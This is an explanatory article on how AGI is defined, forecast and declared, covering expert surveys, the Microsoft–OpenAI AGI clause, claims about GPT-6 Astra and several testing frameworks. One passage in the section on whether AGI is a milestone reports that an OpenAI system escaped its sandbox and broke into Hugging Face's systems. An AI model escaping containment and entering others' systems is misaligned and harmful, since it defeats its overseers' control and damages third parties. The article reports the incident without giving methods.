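# Milestone signals and scenarios for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence

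## Signals, scenarios and how one informs the other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive work. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s the idea belonged to a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when most of their field had lost interest. It has since become the stated goal of several companies that build and sell AI models, and a planning problem for governments. These groups disagree about what would count as AGI and how close it is.

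Milestone signals are observable events or measurements, such as a test score or a change in employment, that people take as evidence of how far AI has come toward general capability. Scenarios are coherent accounts of plausible futures that people write to prepare for more than one outcome. Planners need scenarios to know which signals are worth watching, and they watch those signals to tell which scenario is unfolding.

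### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its economic effect, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because work has prices and wages that can be measured. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 commentary by Notes from the Circus, raises the deeper objection that economic value depends on what people want, so it can change while the system stays the same. If the price of legal drafting collapsed, a drafting system would be worth less even if it remained just as capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's mission around AGI in *Our principles* without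 defining the term.

Other definitions require AI to do every task. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a very high bar, since failing at a single task is enough to miss it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used HLMI for an easier milestone, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues give both meanings in a single study, most of which they say was drafted by language models and then checked and revised by the researchers. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore refer to different events.

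Small changes in wording matter more than one would expect. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones ought to arrive at nearly the same time. Yet in the latest round of the survey, reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation an even chance only by 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide and suspects that wording plays a part. Sarma and colleagues, discussing an earlier round with a similar gap, suggest that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. The survey question concerns only what people could build, but respondents may well have read deployment into it.

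The 2042 date also calls for caution because the researchers answered in December 2024, about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio notes that people at the leading developers are probably underrepresented.

A third approach compares mental abilities rather than work. Sarma and colleagues summarise one version, in which an AGI matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Such definitions suit detailed testing and reveal jaggedness, meaning expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that humans find easy. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on One Useful Thing, the management professor Ethan Mollick uses a narrower definition, under which an AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concludes that Anthropic's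 model Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most jobs, since using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. If generality is what counts, AGI arrived several years ago, but if AGI means outdoing the best humans at everything, it is a much later event.

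An agreed definition of AGI would probably not end the disagreement about it. In October 2026, Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers the same definition: a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that such a system already exists, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The survey is small, but it fits the view of Sarma and colleagues that definitions explain some of the disagreement and leave much of it unexplained.

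### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even once AGI is defined, "the arrival of AGI" can refer to three separate events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the moment when people have built that capability into widely used products and workflows. The third event, transformation, begins later still, when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale.

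Years can separate these events. When US factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. The delay may be shorter for AI because developers can distribute software through the cloud almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might also shorten the delay by helping with their own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events.

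The same separation applies to signals, since test scores are evidence about capability and unemployment figures are evidence about transformation. Flat productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence that a capability does not exist, and an excellent test result is weak evidence that jobs are about to disappear.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study, to find out where along this chain people disagree. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the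 two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how those abilities would affect employment. Anthropic's staff see the technology up close, but they also work for a company that sells it, and the survey can't show which group is right.

### Forecasts, scenarios and triggers

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or when, usually with a probability. The survey date of 2042 for HLMI is an example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports others, from a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters that the institute surveys every month. Once the date has passed, one can check a forecast against what happened if the question was precise enough.

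A scenario describes one plausible future in enough detail for someone to test a plan against it, and its author need not believe that it will come true. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume three paths of AI capability and calculate each one's effect on the US economy by 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and barely changes unemployment. On the substantial path, GDP rises by 8% and employment in cognitive work falls by 4%. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A finance ministry could ask whether its unemployment insurance could cope with the extreme path without first deciding how likely that path is.

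Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan. The planners prepare for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is sensible advice, but a ministry with a limited budget can't prepare equally for everything, and at some point it has to give one future more weight than another.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up development. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a roadmap and then worked to fulfil it.

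A leading indicator is a signal that changes before the development it is meant to warn of. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves may be one, because a rise in it might precede a general acceleration. A trigger is a signal level, set in advance, at which someone makes a decision or reviews a plan. A government can watch a leading indicator for years without tying a decision to it, and can tie a decision, such as extending unemployment benefits, to a figure that changes late.

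OpenAI's charter contains an early example of a trigger. The company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. This trigger is weak because it rests on a forecast, and it is unclear who would make the estimate, since the charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Sarma and colleagues prefer observable conditions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. They want such an event to prompt a reassessment of plans, not a predetermined response.

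### What makes a good milestone

In a 2023 post, the software engineer Steve Newman listed four properties of a good milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should relate to important events in AI progress, such as a gain in a crucial capability or an effect on the economy. It should measure the thing of interest directly. It should also rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the definition as worded but not its purpose.

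Newman worries that direct measurement relies on proxies that may fail for AI. The bar exam works tolerably well for judging whether a person can practise law, because people who pass usually have the other skills the job requires. A language model can pass by drawing on a vast store of training text and still lack the memory and reliability that a lawyer needs. His example of a degenerate solution is Racter, a program that produced a published book in 1984. This met the milestone "first book by a computer", but readers cared about the book only because a computer had written it. As a remedy, he prefers real tasks with economic stakes, but he concedes that once AI can do a kind of paid work cheaply, competition may remove the opportunities that the milestone was meant to measure.

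The list should include a fifth property, resistance to manipulation. Racter's book was a stunt that misled none of its readers, but a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to look for weak points in a measure and the staff to find them.

Both problems arise because one can't infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. Roitblat (2025) explains this point of logic in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, using a puzzle about a chessboard. If two opposite corners are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. Or it could use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners had the same colour, leaving unequal numbers of each. Both methods give the right answer, but only the colour argument carries over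 to a larger board without starting again. A test that records only answers can't show which method was used. Roitblat also argues that current types of model cannot reach AGI, which is a much more contestable claim, but his point about tests doesn't depend on it.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This particularly affects benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. This happened to MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models then clustered in the high 80s. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that it measures recall instead of reasoning.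 A held-out test guards against contamination as long as the organisers keep the items from developers.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems explore unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests.

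### Weighing a signal across scenarios

Scenario mapping means stating in advance which observations each scenario leads one to expect. Bayes' rule then gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind. For a scenario S and an observed signal E,

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

The probability of a scenario after a signal is its probability before the signal, multiplied by the chance of the signal if that scenario is true, and divided by the overall chance of the signal, summed across all the scenarios. How far a signal shifts the odds between two scenarios depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is under one than under the other. Even an impressive signal changes nothing if it is equally likely in every scenario.

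The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a planner assigns a 30% probability to AI progress slowing, 50% to it continuing at its present pace, and 20% to it taking off because AI speeds up AI research. She then picks a signal, such as an AI system completing a month-long research project alone, and judges that the chance of seeing it within two years is 10% in the first scenario, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. If the signal appears in that time, she multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of the signal in that scenario, which gives 0.03, 0.20 and 0.16. Dividing each product by their total, 0.39, gives updated probabilities of about 8%, 51% and 41%.

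Now suppose a developer can make the signal appear half the time when it is not real. Under the slow scenario, the planner would see a real signal with probability 0.1 and a false one with probability 0.45 (half of the remaining 0.9), for a total of 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.70 and 0.90 for the other two scenarios.

| Scenario | Before the signal | Chance of a real signal | After, if nobody can fake it | Chance of an apparent signal | After, if faking works half the time |
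|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 0.10 | 8% | 0.55 | 24% |
| Continued | 50% | 0.40 | 51% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Take-off | 20% | 0.80 | 41% | 0.90 | 26% |

The planner sees the same evidence in both cases. With an honest signal, the probability of take-off rises by 21 percentage points. With a signal that a developer can fake, it rises by about 6, because the likelihood ratio between take-off and slow progress drops from 8 to about 1.6. The mere possibility of faking weakens the signal, even if the planner never catches anyone cheating. The example may understate this effect, since it assumes that faking is equally common in every scenario. A developer whose real progress has stalled plausibly has the strongest motive to fake, which would weaken the signal further.

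The absence of the signal, however, is just as informative when faking is possible. If two years pass and nothing appears, even though developers have every reason to claim the milestone, the planner should still move to about 44%, 49% and 7%. The possibility of faking halves the chance of seeing nothing under every scenario, so the ratios between those chances stay the same.

Several signals together can shift a planner's probabilities more than one can, provided that they are independent within each scenario. A second genuine signal of the same strength would raise the probability of take-off from 41% to about 61%. If the second signal only repeats the first in another form, it should not change the planner's estimate any further. Two scores that a developer reports for the same model on the same day may be close to such a repeat.

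## Declaring AGI: the Microsoft–OpenAI contract and the claims about GPT-6 Astra

The simplest milestone signal would be a developer announcing that it has built AGI. For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI meant that such an announcement could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies appear to have removed that condition by the time OpenAI's president welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" in September 2026.

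### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed from there. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. The worry is understandable, because the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and OpenAI stood to regain control of technology that Microsoft had spent more than $13 billion supporting.

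In December 2024, the news outlet The Information reported a more concrete definition, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. An undisclosed 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Willison quotes the reported total, about $100 billion.

The profit-based definition is an odd measure of general capability because one hugely profitable narrow product could meet it. It makes more sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft could not lose its rights until the full return was within reach. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone might still have had to judge whether systems could earn money they had not yet earned.

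In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The verdict now mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But a verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share agreement with Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030.

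The panel could reject a premature claim of AGI, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI chose to make one. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply. In a joint statement that Willison dates to February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not disclose the definition.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the deal again two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but loses exclusivity, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers, and The Decoder reports, that the AGI clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato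 para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel, nor any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI. The contract itself remains private, so these are interpretations of a public summary, but they are very plausible and appear to describe the terms still in force.

In effect, the companies replaced the arrival of AGI, which they had struggled to define, with two dates and a cap on payments. They probably did this for ordinary commercial reasons. Exame points to OpenAI's plans to win more corporate customers and prepare for a stock-market listing. Still, the two companies with the most money at stake in a definition of AGI tried at least two ways of deciding when it had arrived before agreeing to terms that don't require them to decide.

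### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On a call with journalists that day, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Antena 3's *CEO-ul Nvidia, Jensen Huang, spune că „AGI a sosit” și felicită OpenAI*, which relays a report by Business Insider.

Brockman was more guarded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but things had turned out differently. He thought AI would cross most people's threshold around this time, but he would not say with which system: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". The AGI Society attributes a firmer remark to him: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

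Earlier in the same interview, Brockman had praised Alan Turing for recognising that "intelligent" was too vague and replacing it with a test that a machine could pass or fail, but Brockman offered no such test for AGI.

On the Sunday after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026), Huang also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, and that another 400,000 were on the way. The AGI Society points out that Huang, like Brockman, specified no definition, test or threshold.

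This was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he based the first, in March, on the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. On an earnings call in late August, less than two weeks before his post about Astra, he called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. Since he had already declared AGI because of OpenClaw, he would quite likely have declared it again in September whatever Astra could do. The likelihood ratio of his statement is therefore close to one, and it should barely change a planner's estimates.

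Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim, because if AGI has arrived and runs on GPUs, customers have a reason to buy more of them. TechRadar interpreted Huang's post this way in *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. For the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and Huang commented that "compute is revenue".

OpenAI sells Astra, and the AGI label may help it attract customers, staff and investors. Since April, OpenAI has apparently had nothing to gain from Microsoft by declaring AGI, but Microsoft has also lost its main reason to dispute a declaration. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal claim would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft would have had revenue at stake. Brockman's remark in September did not commit OpenAI to anything or require anyone to check it.

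Huang's endorsement of Astra adds little to what Brockman had already claimed, because the two men are not independent. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman calls Nvidia OpenAI's "preferred compute partner" and says that OpenAI needs Nvidia's chips. Huang is therefore a supplier endorsing a product made with his own company's hardware.

A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, and Brockman has seen more of OpenAI's models than his critics have. But researchers with no stake in Astra's sales were also divided. Ben Goertzel, who helped champion the idea of AGI in the 1990s, told Musser he had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, objected that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the entire internet to learn.

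Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that AGI arrived years before Astra's release, with the first large language models. In his view, they qualify because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

The October Cybernews poll and Mollick's November verdict of "almost" on Fable 5.2 suggest that opinion was still divided later in the autumn.

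### What the AGI Society found

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which is linked to a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test, so it collected many, ranging from Turing's imitation game to video games, robotics and driverless cars. They include a ten-task checklist by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

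Astra's results were nearly perfect in one area but included a good deal of failure in others. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 scores already mentioned, the Society cites OpenAI's own figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable because each benchmark has its own tasks and scoring.

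Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must originate something that its designers cannot explain by its design.

The Society's most useful warning is against crediting one system with abilities that several systems have shown between them. Its example is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move, which OpenAI disclosed within days of the two claims. The proof is a remarkable achievement if it holds up, but OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced it and that Astra formalised and verified the result afterwards.

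This matters because generality is a property of a single system. A company that owned a chess program, a translation program and a medical diagnosis program would not have AGI, however good each was. A developer with many models can easily make them look like one general system by announcing the best result of each in the same week.

Testing is complicated because current systems often call on other software, and a developer could combine several models behind one interface. Evaluators would then have to run all the tests on that combined product, with its harness fixed. Nobody had done this for Astra when the Society published its comparison. Brockman's remark about the previous, present and next model makes the problem worse because it leaves open which system a critic should examine.

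### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for the right test is misguided. In 2025, after an earlier OpenAI model, o3, set off a similar dispute, they argued that AGI is not a milestone and that a company's declaration of it gives nobody a reason to act.

They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. The explosion of a bomb was unmistakable, and its use had immediate consequences for the war and for world politics. They see no level of AI capability at which something similarly unmistakable happens. They imagine a much more competent version of o3 that can find any web page and run any program it downloads. It would play chess better than any human, because it could download a chess engine, and it would arguably satisfy several definitions of AGI. Yet it still couldn't learn new skills from experience without further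 training, and it would probably fail at many real jobs.

They also expect no sudden impact, since businesses would need years to reorganise their work, as they did with electricity. They therefore conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI for its expected effects but define it by a system's properties, and the same system can have large or small effects depending on how society uses it.

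The history of the Microsoft contract both complicates and supports this view. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, a declaration of AGI would have mattered a great deal to at least two companies. But that effect came from a contract clause, and the companies could remove it by rewriting the clause, without any change in what the models could do.

Their argument about slow impact is weaker for security, because dangerous capabilities can do harm before anyone deploys them widely. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to time each response according to the relevant kind of evidence. Policies for workers can wait for observed changes in employment, but safety and security measures should respond to capability itself, for example when AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

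An incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates the difference, because it did not depend on any business reorganising its work. An OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company was running it, and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman acknowledged that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out.

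This seems like a serious objection to waiting for economic effects, but it does little to justify using AGI as a milestone. The system that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be good at law or medicine. A government worried about such attacks should measure hacking ability directly, and it would lose valuable time if it waited for a judgment on whether a system was generally intelligent.

Another reply is that a strict definition does supply a threshold. Suppose AGI means expert-level performance at every task. Progress may be jagged, so that AI reaches expert level at translation years before plumbing, but there would still be a date on which it reached that level at the last remaining task. If tᵢ is the date for task i, then the date of AGI is

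T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

This is coherent if the list of tasks is fixed and AI eventually masters all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would question the first condition, because people move to new kinds of work as machines take over the old ones. One could answer by fixing the list in advance, for example to all the tasks people did for pay in 2025.

Even with a fixed list, T would be hard to observe, because no sample of successes can show that a system has mastered the whole list. A system that fails one task in every 200 would still have about a 22% chance of passing all 300 tasks in a random sample (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22).

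T would also come late. It depends entirely on the task that is hardest for AI, which may matter little. AI could have become able to do the tasks that matter most for employment or security years earlier. T is a coherent threshold, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong if they mean that none exists, but a planner who waited for it would probably be among the last to react.

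## Definitions turned into tests: levels, cognitive profiles and checklists

A planner could track how many tasks on a list AI has mastered, how well it does them and where it still fails, rather than waiting for it to master them all. Several groups have tried to make this possible by turning definitions of AGI into scales, test batteries and checklists.

### Google DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's

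*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English prose would be compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and the paper sorts it into just two categories, "narrow" and "general".

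| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly | None |
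| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The levels clear up some of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks it arrived with the first large language models, is describing what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter three levels higher, at Virtuoso, and suggest that Competent AGI best matches many other definitions.

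"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability, on a second scale that describes how people use a system, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but whoever deploys the system still chooses among them. That choice affects the risks. For example, people may trust a consultant too much, and an agent may pursue goals that its users did not intend.

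OpenAI's scale mixes capability with autonomy. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Agents rank above reasoners, so a system seems to move up the scale partly by acting more independently. OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second, but it had not published a test that others could use to check this self-rating.

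DeepMind also sells the kind of system that its levels classify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the company with documenting its framework publicly but objects that no fixed procedure governs revisions. Benchmark selection and the certification of results also remain linked to DeepMind. Still, an outsider can dispute a claim that a system reaches the 90th percentile more easily than a claim that it is a "reasoner".

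The bigger difficulty is that Morris and colleagues supply no test either. They say a test should include open-ended tasks and new tasks that testers keep adding, but they don't say which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They ask for a given standard on "most" cognitive tasks in one place, but elsewhere they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably below 100%. If "most" is enough, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks is a Competent AGI, which they think may bring rapid social change. Under the stricter standard, it is still an Emerging AGI, like the chatbots of 2023.

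According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the levels for treating generality as all or nothing. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable test. The paper, by more than 30 researchers led from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is the source of the definition mentioned earlier that compares AI with a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results and that has shaped most major intelligence tests. Each domain contributes up to 10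 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
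| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Within each domain, the points go to narrower abilities. Retrieval, for example, has six points for fluency and four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Both models got four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations. Storage means learning new things and keeping them, such as remembering the plot of a user's draft novel from the day before.

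These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for Astra or any other model released that year.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the scores to argue that AI is already halfway to AGI and that most of the rest will take only business-as-usual research and engineering. Khoja, who also co-authored the study, forecasts a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

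"Halfway" accurately describes GPT-5's score but may be misleading about how much work remains. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Those three domains account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Khoja may be right that ordinary research will supply those 23 points, but the earlier gains are poor evidence for it because they came from other domains.

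The framework specifies tasks but not the test questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise its system's score by training on the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise evaluators to rephrase questions to check for contamination. However, two graders may reach different totals, and a developer could easily grade its own model generously.

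### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 DeepMind returned to the testing problem it had left open in 2023. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides general intelligence into ten parts, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and holding back a tempting response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

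Under the protocol, evaluators first give the system a broad set of held-out tasks for each faculty, and an independent third party audits the tasks and results. The evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The sample should consist of demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. A percentile therefore means something quite different from what it meant in 2023. A system could write better legal prose than half of all adults with a high-school education and still be far worse than half of all lawyers, so anyone who quotes a percentile should name the comparison group.

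In another respect, the new standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because few people in the sample could beat the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well short of half.

Burnell and colleagues present three hypothetical profiles and did not measure any real system. They say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework on Google's blog, they also launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to build the missing tests.

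The two ten-part frameworks treat tools differently, which could decide how a current system scores on memory. Many AI products make up for a lack of lasting memory by feeding earlier material back into the model or by searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and focus on how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism.

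Suppose an AI assistant writes notes to a file and consults them the next morning. An evaluator following Burnell and colleagues could give it credit for remembering, while one following Hendrycks and colleagues might give it none for memory storage. The first approach seems more sensible for someone deciding whether to use the assistant, since people also rely on notes. But Burnell and colleagues concede that tools can make a test invalid. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, a test meant to measure its memory measures its ability to search instead.

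### Averages and minimums

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores to get one overall score, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. They warn that a system scoring 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would average 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia and need to relearn its context in every interaction.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as two points on a continuum. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

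Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati's measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| System | Average | Fourati's measure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
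| Hypothetical: nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | between 35% and 40% | 0% |
| Hypothetical: all ten domains at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 24% | 0% |

(Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

The ranking of the two hypothetical systems depends on the summary used. A planner who saw only the averages would think the first system was almost an AGI and might bring her plans forward. If she saw only the minimums, she would think it had got no further than GPT-4, and she would miss every improvement outside memory storage. Fourati's measure would place it well behind the even system, but she couldn't tell from that number why.

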